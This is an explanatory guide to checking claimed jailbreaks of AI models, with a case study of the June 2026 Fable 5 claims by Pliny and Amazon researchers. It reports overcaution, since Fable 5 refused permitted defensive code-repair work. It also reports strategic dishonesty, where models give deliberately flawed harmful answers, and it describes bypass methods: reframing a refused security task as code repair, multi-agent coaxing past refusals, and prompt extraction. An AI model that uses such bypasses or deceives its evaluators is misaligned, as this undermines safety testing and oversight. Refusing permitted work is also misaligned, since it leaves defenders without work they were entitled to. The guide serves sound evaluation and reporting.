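One remedy is to have several judges recheck each apparent success. A study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did this in June 2026 with a panel of three AI judges. Its later revision, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), explains why three weren't enough. One judge had confirmed 99% to 100% of the answers it reviewed, so the panel's rule "degenerated to a single vote". If the rule required two votes out of three, for example, an answer with that judge's near-automatic yes needed only one more.

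The revised study adds Fable 5.1 and uses a panel of five judges from five companies, and at least four judges must agree. An attacking AI model turned 7,826 harmful requests into several kinds of jailbreak attempts. A fast judge scored the answers during each attack, and the panel later reviewed those the fast judge flagged.

The share of flagged answers that the panel upheld depended heavily on the attack. For Fable 5, the panel upheld 59.9% of the flagged answers from one automated search method but only 29.6% from another. For Opus 4.8, it upheld 15.5% from the second method, so anyone who relied on the fast judge would have reported more than six times as many jailbreaks as the panel upheld.

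The panel's members also disagreed with each other. Four each labeled between 58% and 67% of the flagged answers harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20% harmful. The success rate therefore depends on how many votes the rule requires. The table covers the two attacks that Franco ran in full on all three models.

| Votes required | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 4.45% | 10.39% | 9.91% |
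| At least 4 of 5 | 2.72% | 5.76% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 0.82% | 1.37% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on which rule is used. Part of Fable 5's lead comes from returning text less often, in only 56% of these attempts compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that returned text, the search attack worked about equally often on both, at 9.7% and 10.1%.

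A panel has limits that adding members won't fix. It reviews only the answers the first judge flagged as successes, so it can remove false successes but can't recover missed ones. Its members may also make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and still wrong by human standards. Franco read small samples by hand but did not run a large human audit.

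In those readings, about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks opened with what looked like a refusal or a safety lecture, then supplied what was asked for anyway. Souly and colleagues had found the opposite with an earlier paper on translation attacks, which printed the start of a GPT-4 answer that appeared to give bomb-making instructions. When they reproduced the attack and read the answers in full, they found nothing anyone could act on. The first lines shown in a cropped screenshot can therefore mislead in either direction, so a human or AI judge needs the whole answer.

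### When to call a subject expert

An ordinary reader can tell whether Corvid 4 has explained the Floating Lamp or changed the subject, but it takes a magician to judge whether the trick would work as explained. AI judges are a poor substitute for a magician. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

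Some models make this harder by giving wrong answers on purpose. According to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, some of the most advanced models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors that make it useless. More capable models do this better. For example, Corvid 4 might recommend a thread that looks right but would snap under the weight of any lamp. Brasskey would post the steps in good faith, and a rubric judge would probably give them full marks.

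The jailbreak can also make the answer worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average capability loss of only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 33.1% for the weaker Haiku 4.5. Reviewers can therefore no longer safely assume that a jailbroken answer from a strong model is rubbish.

Researchers can measure this damage without handling anything dangerous. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) used models trained to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, where anyone can check the answers. Halyard could train a copy of Corvid 4 to refuse arithmetic and see whether Brasskey's prompt gets it to answer correctly. If it does, the prompt leaves the model's abilities largely intact. That still wouldn't prove that the four steps are right, since Corvid 4 may be better at arithmetic than at stagecraft.

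An expert is worth the trouble when the claim depends on accuracy and a mistake either way would matter. A few precautions make the consultation safer:

- Ask before sending anything, and choose someone who already works with such material and whom neither Brasskey nor Halyard pays.
- Send the answer through an encrypted channel, without the jailbreak prompt. The expert doesn't need the method to judge the result.
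- Ask for a verdict such as "would work", "would partly work" or "would fail", and for the best-known public source of the same information. Don't ask the expert to correct the errors, because the corrected version could be more dangerous than anything the model wrote.
- Ask for a judgment on paper. A magician can hang up a lamp and see, but nobody should test a recipe for a poison.
- Mix the answer with one or two others, such as a published explanation and a deliberately wrong one, and don't say which is which. An expert who has heard that an AI wrote the text may be too impressed or too dismissive.

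In many countries, some material, such as sexual content involving children, is illegal even to keep or forward. The checker shouldn't send it to an expert, and should get legal advice or contact the authorities instead.

If the harm would be severe, a second expert is useful, since the first may simply be wrong.

### Whether the developer meant to block it

An accurate answer may still be one the developer allows. The checker therefore needs to find out whether Halyard's rules protect the Floating Lamp or treat it as a beginner's trick, regardless of how shocking the answer seems.

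Anthropic has published unusually detailed rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. They sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do | What it means if an answer gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything | A safeguard failed |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users | A safeguard failed, though professionals do this work every day |
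| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin | A minor jailbreak at most |
| Benign use | Debugging, managing patches | Allow, apart from accidental blocks | Usually nothing |

Fraud, cheating in games and solving captchas fall outside these four categories, although separate classifiers block some of these requests. A Fable 5 answer that helps with a scam is therefore little evidence about its cybersecurity classifiers. It might still be a jailbreak of another safeguard, so the claimant should specify which one.

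When a claim involves finding software flaws, answering the third question requires answering the fourth. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find ordinary flaws, because defenders need to fix them, but not flaws that are hard for other widely available models to find. Whether the classifiers should have blocked a particular finding therefore depends on what those other models can do.

The checker should also use rules that predate the claim. Anthropic published this list after Fable 5 came back in July, so it is an imperfect guide to what the company intended in June. If Halyard declares the Floating Lamp unprotected the day after Brasskey's post, an archived copy of the earlier rules is better evidence than the new ones. If there are no detailed rules, the checker can look at the developer's usage policy and at how the model responds to the plain request. A consistent refusal suggests that the developer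 wanted the model to refuse, but it may also come from an overcautious safety margin.

### Claims about leaked system prompts

Brasskey might instead post two pages of text headed "Corvid 4's secret instructions". The four steps for checking an answer don't fit this claim well, because the text isn't dangerous in itself and "accurate" here means that it matches what Halyard wrote.

When someone claims to have extracted a model's instructions, the main risk is that the model invented convincing ones. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) notes that outsiders usually can't verify an extracted prompt, because companies keep most of the originals private. The paper treats an extraction as plausible if several different attempts return exactly the same text.

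People who collect leaked prompts rely on the same idea. *AISPA* (2026) reports that maintainers of several online collections, when asked how they check new entries, said they repeat the extraction in separate chats, then check that the text is consistent and makes sense for the product. The paper also compares collections and shows that a poor match didn't always mean a fake. Two versions of GPT-5's prompt overlapped by only 26.1% because the collectors had extracted them on different dates with different tools switched on.

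Matching copies of a leaked prompt are good evidence only if people obtained them independently. Ten people who paste the same text from one post count as one source. A model may also have learned an old leaked prompt from the web during training and recite it in every chat, which would look consistent. The evidence is stronger if the text mentions something too recent or too obscure for the model to have learned that way.

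A published original is better evidence than any number of matching copies. *Just Ask* compared its extraction from Claude Code with prompts that others had recovered from the software package, and its extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast with the prompt xAI had released. The Grok extraction scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. That score shows that the extraction captured the gist, but not that any particular sentence is genuine, so a reporter shouldn't quote a line of a leaked prompt as the company's words without finding it in the original.

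A genuine prompt leak can be newsworthy, for example if it shows that the company instructed the model to favour its own products. If Halyard told Corvid 4 to keep its prompt secret, extracting it counts as a jailbreak in the broad sense. But the leak doesn't show that Corvid 4 would explain a protected trick, because nothing in it should have triggered the classifier that guards the tricks.

### Comparing the answer with what people could already get

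If the magician says the four steps would work, and Halyard's rules required Corvid 4 to withhold them, then Brasskey has found a real jailbreak. How much it matters depends on whether a determined stranger could have learned the secret without Corvid 4.

The scores from the earlier questions don't show whether the answer is what the claim says it is. Souly and colleagues chose test requests that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, so that publishing the answers would do no harm. A jailbreak could therefore get a perfect StrongREJECT score on all 313 requests and only save its user an hour of work.

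To measure the gain, the checker compares the jailbroken answer with what other sources supply:

1. Write down the task and a time limit, such as "explain how the Floating Lamp works, in one hour".
2. Have someone who hasn't seen Corvid 4's answer try it with a search engine and a library.
3. Put the plain question to weaker models that anyone can use, as many times as Brasskey asked Corvid 4.
4. Give all the answers to the magician without saying where each came from.

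The person in the second step should not have seen the answer. Someone who knows that the secret is black thread can search for "floating lamp black thread" and find an old forum post in seconds, which makes the secret look public. Someone who knows only the name of the trick might search all afternoon. Similarly, a weaker model has a much easier job if the checker shows it the faulty line of a program and asks what is wrong with it than if it has to find that line among a million others.

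Public information can still be hard to use. If the four steps were scattered across three books, one of them in Hungarian, Corvid 4 saved its user work by putting them together. Conversely, Anthropic lowers its estimate of the gain if only some of a technique's many outputs work, because the user then needs the expertise to sort them. If 14 of Brasskey's 15 successful answers contain a fatal mistake and only a magician could pick out the good one, most people who can use the jailbreak already know the trick.

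### Two ways to rate severity

Anthropic has made this comparison part of a draft rating system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. In June 2026, CNAS proposed its own four axes for the US government, which partly overlap with Anthropic's system.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's name | CNAS's name |
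|---|---|---|
| How far the output takes a user beyond what was already available | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks or subjects the technique works on | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| How little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Whether it lasts through long conversations and tasks the model carries out by itself | No separate axis | Depth |
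| How easily other people can get the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion |

On Anthropic's scale, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a first rating. The assessor can later raise that rating, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another, but can never lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

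Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would get a serious rating. If a jailbroken model found it today, the rating would be CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero. A severity rating therefore needs a date, like the rest of the evidence.

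Other scales give more weight to other factors. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The share of companies and models affected accounts for 40% of the score, flexibility across subjects for 30%, and the danger of the output for 30%. A technique that works on every model and every subject therefore gets at least 7 out of 10, however dangerous its output is. On Anthropic's scale, the same technique would get CJS-0 if it revealed only what a search engine would. Anyone quoting a severity score in a headline should name the scale it comes from.

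### The objection that developers can define failures away

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares these scales with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 rating for software flaws. It warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have the same credibility problem as a software maker that scores its own bugs.

The capability-gain axis gives some grounds for this worry. Whoever picks the "widely available" tools for the comparison can choose ones that make the gain look small, and a score of zero ends the assessment. For instance, Anthropic's own tests found that weaker models could reproduce the demonstration in the Amazon report. The baseline also rises whenever any company releases a stronger model. If five developers all release models that give away the Floating Lamp, each can point to the other four and say that its own leak added nothing.

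Anthropic's rule against lowering a rating afterwards is only a partial answer, because a developer can still give low ratings in the first place.

Anyone can make the comparison, not just the developer, by putting the same question to a search engine and three weaker models. If Halyard says the trick was already public, it can name the book and page. Refusing to consider capability gain would also favour claimants. Brasskey has as much reason to exaggerate the gain as Halyard has to play it down, and without a comparison it could present a coin trick from a children's annual as a serious danger.

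The criterion is therefore sound, but a developer's score for its own model deserves little weight unless the developer publishes the comparison behind it or an outsider repeats that comparison. Resilient Cyber proposes moving the scale to a neutral body, preferably the security nonprofit OWASP, though Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it. Testing other models would help with the problem of the five leaking developers, because the assessors could see that the whole industry had the same fault without letting each company use the others as an excuse.

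## The Claude Fable 5 claims of June 2026, checked step by step

In June 2026, two parties said they had bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X, and researchers at Amazon wrote a report that reached the White House. The claims involve different methods and evidence, and Anthropic responded to each differently, so they need separate checks.

### Two claims in three days

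Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. On June 10, Pliny announced on X that the model was "liberated". SecurityWeek reports that Pliny described a method using several AI agents and said the method had extracted useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny posted several screenshots and what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt.

Amazon's researchers were testing the model in the same week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they found a way to get information that could help a cyberattack, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that other companies' models also worried him.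 According to Fortune (2026), it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take the model down. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. By about 10 p.m., both models were offline for everyone.

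Nothing in these accounts connects the order to Pliny's post.

### How some coverage merged the claims

Around June 23, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in a two-sentence post, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), that Fable 5's restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". The post doesn't name who bypassed it or mention Anthropic's replies. Several commenters assumed it was about Pliny, and one linked to an X post, although Amazon's report had been in the news for ten days by then.

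CNAS wrote that officials had received reports of jailbreaks by Amazon "and several other companies". Axios had made the weaker claim that at least five other companies called officials. The Decoder likewise describes executives who raised security concerns. If those companies had only heard about Amazon's result, they were all reporting the same finding.

Merging Pliny's and Amazon's claims makes both look better supported than they are, because the export-control order then seems to confirm Pliny's screenshots, and the screenshots seem to show what Amazon found. Merging them also makes Anthropic's defence seem to apply to both. The company said that some of Pliny's outputs did not come from Fable 5, but it never said that about Amazon's.

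### Pliny's screenshots

Anthropic's rebuttal is the best public evidence that any of Pliny's screenshots are authentic. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that those it had produced contained only general information from public sources. This concedes that Fable 5 wrote at least some of the text. The concession deserves more weight than the denial because it was against the company's interest.

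The article doesn't identify the outputs Anthropic disowned or the model that wrote them. Opus 4.8 is an obvious candidate for the chemistry answers, because at launch Anthropic had set Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry requests to it. A method that uses several agents could also mix in text from other models. Pliny could therefore have misattributed the answers to Fable 5 in good faith.

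Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so it was in a good position to settle this by listing the screenshots with the model behind each one. SecurityWeek's report includes no such list. Anthropic had probably deleted the June 10 records by about July 10, unless it kept them for an investigation.

The conversation's context is just as hard to check. When several agents pass text to one another, the visible exchange may be only a small part of what Fable 5 received. A checker would need to see every message the agents sent, along with the system prompt and settings.

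No success rate or independent rerun of Pliny's method seems to be public. Outsiders had only about two days after the post to attempt a rerun before Fable 5 went offline. It came back with a new classifier, so nobody outside Anthropic can now test the original system.

Other tests are only indirect evidence. Before launch, an unnamed outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5, and none got it to comply with a harmful single-message request about cyberattacks. That makes it less likely that a known technique would have worked, but Pliny claimed a more elaborate method. Franco (2026) ran automated attacks with other prompts and concluded that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This makes it more plausible that some method worked, but doesn't show that Pliny's did.

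Fable 5's special classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Psychological manipulation, one of the subjects in the post, was not on Anthropic's list, so an answer about it could show that Pliny had overcome the model's refusal, but not that a classifier had failed. Explosives, another subject in the post, might count as chemistry, but this is unclear from the launch announcement.

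Anthropic said the whole demonstration consisted of coaxing the model into continuing despite its refusals. It said nearly all language models share this limitation and that the method left the separate classifiers intact. Its response disputes the importance of Pliny's result more than its existence, since getting past a refusal is still a jailbreak in the broader sense.

### What Anthropic offered in support of its reply

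SecurityWeek quotes no logs, comparisons or expert opinions in support of Anthropic's reply. Anthropic could easily have supported its claim that the answers contained only public information. For each answer, it could have named a textbook or website with the same content, or asked a chemist to compare them. If the information really was general, this would have carried little risk.

Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone getting past its safeguards to produce dangerous content. SecurityWeek reported this in the week of the launch, so the review can have covered only a few days of Fable 5's use. SecurityWeek didn't report how many conversations Anthropic examined or how it searched them. If the search relied on detectors similar to the classifiers, it could have missed the same answers the classifiers missed. The review is some evidence against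 a widespread failure, but it is weak evidence on whether one skilled user got past the safeguards.

The alleged system prompt should be the easiest part of Pliny's post to check, since Anthropic says it publishes its system prompts. A reader can compare the two texts if the published version dates from the same days in June. Even a perfect match would not show that a classifier had failed. SecurityWeek does not report any comment from Anthropic on whether the text was genuine.

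Pliny does not appear to have answered Anthropic's points in public, but this isn't evidence that Anthropic was right. Pliny could have given the full conversations to a trusted third party, and Anthropic could have confirmed to the same person which model wrote each answer.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read it at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they presented the job as ordinary code repair. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the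 repairs.

Moussouris considers this normal defensive work and says every capable model must be able to do it. But a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, and Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution. In the *Atlantic* passage that Willison quotes, she said the company was not paying her. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Kahn cites an Axios report that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", but her politics don't affect whether she described the report accurately.

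Moussouris's description largely agrees with Anthropic's, but they differ on one important detail, which is whether Fable 5 wrote exploit code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, mentions only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions test scripts but no exploit. The scripts and the exploit code may be the same thing, since one way to test a repair is to check that an attack no longer works.

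Under Anthropic's July rules, the classifiers should let Fable 5 repair simple or known flaws but block it from writing exploits. Most of what Amazon found therefore looks like permitted work that Fable 5 was too cautious to do at first, but the exploit looks like something a classifier should have blocked. Anthropic calls the behaviour a "borderline case" and says it involved only routine defensive work.

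Nobody disputes that the conversations took place or that Fable 5 wrote the answers, so Amazon's claim passes the checks on authenticity and model much more easily than Pliny's. The settings and the success rate per attempt have not been published. The remaining dispute is about how much the answers would help an attacker.

### "Verbal evidence" and a "trusted partner"

On June 12, Anthropic complained that the government had "only given us verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. In the same paragraph, the company said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. So Anthropic had seen written evidence, though apparently the government hadn't provided it.

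The complaint was a reasonable objection to procedure. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and a company can't properly answer a finding that officials won't identify. But the complaint doesn't show that the finding was weak. CNAS later wrote that Anthropic had described the jailbreak as supported only by verbal evidence, which leaves out the written report Anthropic also reviewed.

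The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", as quoted by CNAS. Amazon's reputation is a good reason to believe that its researchers saw what they reported. So is its financial interest in Anthropic, since Herrera and Nolan put its investment at $13 billion or more. But Anthropic disputed how dangerous the results were, and a trusted partner can be wrong about that. It never accused the researchers of inventing anything.

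### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave no capability gain. It tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report and found that many less capable models could also identify them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit. Anthropic named eight of these models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

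If those results are right, an attacker gained very little from this particular output, and blocking Fable 5 would not have stopped anyone from getting the exploit. The Haiku result in particular suggests that the exploit was easy to produce, rather than that Fable 5's closest rivals had caught up.

Anthropic did not publish the prompts, the outputs or the number of tries. It also did not say whether the other models had to search the code themselves or got hints about where to look. Fable 5's refusal also complicates the comparison. Anthropic said on June 12 that other public models could find these flaws without any bypass, so the weaker models may have answered a plain question that Fable 5 refused.

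Outside experts supported Anthropic's conclusion, but they don't seem to have repeated its tests. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter saying that GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi could review code in a similar way. Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read Amazon's paper. Luta Security later repeated that other leading models would find the same bugs. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. His claim is also unverified and concerns a different task.

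Moussouris says Amazon's researchers gave the same code to Opus, so their report may include a comparison that Anthropic didn't design.

Even a perfect comparison on these flaws would not show what Fable 5 could have done with the same method on a harder task. Known and planted bugs can be so easy that a weak model and a strong one both find them all. Such a test can still show that a safeguard let a security task through. Anthropic says that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". This describes the results in the report, which is a narrower claim than saying the technique could never expose such capabilities.

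### The government's case

The administration does not seem to have published a technical analysis of the jailbreak. Readers have to piece together its case from officials' remarks and Anthropic's documents, but the case is stronger than it would seem from a list of minor bugs.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and only the safeguards keep the public from using its full hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the models, describes a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of 250 tries, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them.

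An official could therefore accept that Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit in Amazon's report and still be worried, because Fable 5 had refused a security task and then done it when it was described differently. If one simple rewording worked within two days of launch, others might unlock abilities that Haiku lacks. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

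Officials also had reason to be unhappy with Anthropic's response. Herrera and Nolan report that the government asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and Anthropic replied that the bypass was simple and possible with other models. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Anthropic produced a fix within about two and a half weeks, which suggests the request was technically reasonable. However, the 90-minute deadline was too short to train and test a classifier.

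Wrongly leaving Fable 5 online could also do more lasting harm than wrongly taking it offline. Anthropic could put it back online after a false alarm, but nobody could take back exploits that attackers had already collected. This argument for caution holds as long as there was a real chance of something worse behind Amazon's finding, even if the finding itself wasn't severe.

Anthropic answered that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, because every model has them. This argument is weaker against a rule that applies only to models at the level of Mythos, but such a rule would restrict a model mainly because of its ability, not because of the jailbreak. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, according to a source close to the company, and officials had not objected.

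The system card also contains evidence that a simple rewording would not unlock everything. When Anthropic gave Fable 5 a set of difficult exploit-writing tasks, its safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test, so it doesn't show whether Amazon's method would have worked on those tasks.

The order is poor evidence of how severe the jailbreak was, because officials had other reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. According to the same report, Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by widening access to Mythos, including to a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Given this pressure, even a minor jailbreak could have prompted the order.

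Some lawyers doubt that the order was legal. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". The objection is serious, but it doesn't help determine whether the jailbreak worked.

### The new classifier and the return of Fable 5

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

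The figure comes without the number of attempts behind it. A tester would need about 300 attempts with no successes to be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% get through. The figure also applies to only one technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier handles a new rewording. Because Anthropic never published how often the technique worked against the old system, outsiders can't tell how much the classifier improved on it.

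Anthropic says the improved classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, the specific technique was fixable, but she was right that a fix would make the model worse for defenders.

The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The newsletter also describes a letter in which Lutnick reportedly says Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity.

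When officials lifted the order, they were approving a different system, with a new classifier and new promises, so their decision doesn't show that the government had changed its mind about June 12.

Anthropic wrote in its June 30 post that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This could be the most important claim in the post, because it would mean that the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards it had found inadequate. But the wording is Anthropic's, and without the center's report, nobody outside can tell what the center tested or what reservations it had.

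### Whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's public statements about universal jailbreaks became simpler within three days. In its June 9 launch post, Anthropic said that outside testing organisations had found none "on long-form agentic tasks so far", meaning long tasks the model carries out by itself, but that AISI had "made progress towards one". In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that no testers had yet found a universal jailbreak and did not mention AISI's progress.

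CNAS simplified in the other direction. It accurately reported that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated work within days, but left out how incomplete the extension was.

The system card quotes AISI's findings. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they had versions that "sometimes enabled multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls", in which the model operates other software. They could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks. AISI called the results interim, said it was still improving the attack, and warned against judging the safeguards' robustness by the time taken.

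The card also gives details of the other tests behind Anthropic's claim.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions and some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
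| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five more on another | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but nothing universal |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 |

The launch post's figure of over 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak seems to come from the public bounty, in which people attacked Opus 4.8, though a reader of the post would naturally assume they attacked Fable 5. The card explains the difference and adds that participants had no API access and could not rewind a conversation after a block. Real attackers may have both advantages.

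Whether AISI had already found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Under the card's definition, a universal jailbreak must unblock "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". Under Davies's stricter definition, it must also work throughout a long harmful process, which AISI had not achieved. CNAS requires only that the same added text work on many different requests. AISI's attack on single questions might meet the CNAS definition, but AISI's summary doesn't specify whether the same text worked for all of them.

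Anthropic's statement is therefore defensible under its own definition, and the launch post's version is more accurate. On June 30 the company repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and added that expert researchers were still trying. It didn't say in that post how far AISI had got since launch.

Anthropic also wrote on June 12 that nobody had yet reported to it even a narrow jailbreak that was concerning and had produced something harmful. This is harder to defend because three days earlier, on launch day, Anthropic had published AISI's account of a jailbreak that sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps. Anthropic may have meant that an invited test harms nobody, or that weaker models could have taken the same steps. Even so, AISI's account was probably stronger evidence of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards than anything known from Pliny's post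 or Amazon's report.

### The status of each assertion

"Established" here means that both sides accept the claim or one side conceded it against its own interest. "Never tested in public" includes claims that were tested but whose test records no outsider appears able to inspect.

| Assertion | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 wrote some of the outputs Pliny posted | Established | Anthropic conceded it |
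| Fable 5 wrote all of them | Disputed | Anthropic denies it but has shown no records |
| Pliny got past the model's own refusals | Established | Anthropic described the method this way |
| Pliny got past a safety classifier | Disputed | Anthropic denies it, and neither side has shown a technical record |
| Pliny's outputs gave capability gain | Disputed | Anthropic calls the information public but has named no sources |
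| Pliny's method works repeatedly | Never tested in public | No success rate or independent rerun |
| The system prompt Pliny posted is genuine | Never tested in public | No published comparison with the original |
| Anthropic's usage review would have found a dangerous bypass | Never tested in public | No published method or sample size |
| Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do a security task it had refused | Established | Moussouris and Anthropic agree |
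| Fable 5 wrote one exploit demonstration for them | Established | Anthropic disclosed it on June 30 |
| Amazon's method unlocked dangerous abilities | Disputed | Officials said it did, while Anthropic and Moussouris said it did not |
| Weaker models could produce the same results | Never tested in public | Anthropic reports tests without prompts or outputs, though outside experts find the result plausible |
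| Amazon's method would work on much harder tasks | Never tested in public | The report used known and planted flaws |
| Other companies also jailbroke Fable 5 | Disputed | CNAS reports jailbreaks, while Axios reports only calls |
| The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases | Never tested in public | Only Anthropic has given the figure |
| Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30 | Disputed | The answer depends on the definition and on unpublished work by AISI |

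## What journalists should require before reporting a jailbreak

Reporters rarely have time to run a prompt 300 times or find a magician. If Brasskey posts in the morning, rival outlets may have the story by lunch, and an editor may want one by four o'clock. A reporter can still meet that deadline with an accurate story, as long as it claims no more than the evidence so far supports.

### What to check in an hour, a day and a week

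| Time | Checks | What the story can then say |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | Find the original post and full-size images, look for the model's name and any fallback notice, and ask both sides for comment | Brasskey has made this claim, and Halyard says this about it |
| A day | Get the full transcript and settings, watch a live demonstration, and run a small test with a control | Corvid 4 gave this answer while we watched, and in this many of our own tries |
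| A week | Run a larger test, have an expert read the answers, and ask a second laboratory to repeat the work | The prompt works about this often, and the answers are right or wrong |

In the first hour, the reporter should write to both sides first, because the replies take longest. The reporter should ask Brasskey which model answered, when, and after how many tries, and request a share link if possible. The reporter should also send Halyard the images and the time of the exchange.

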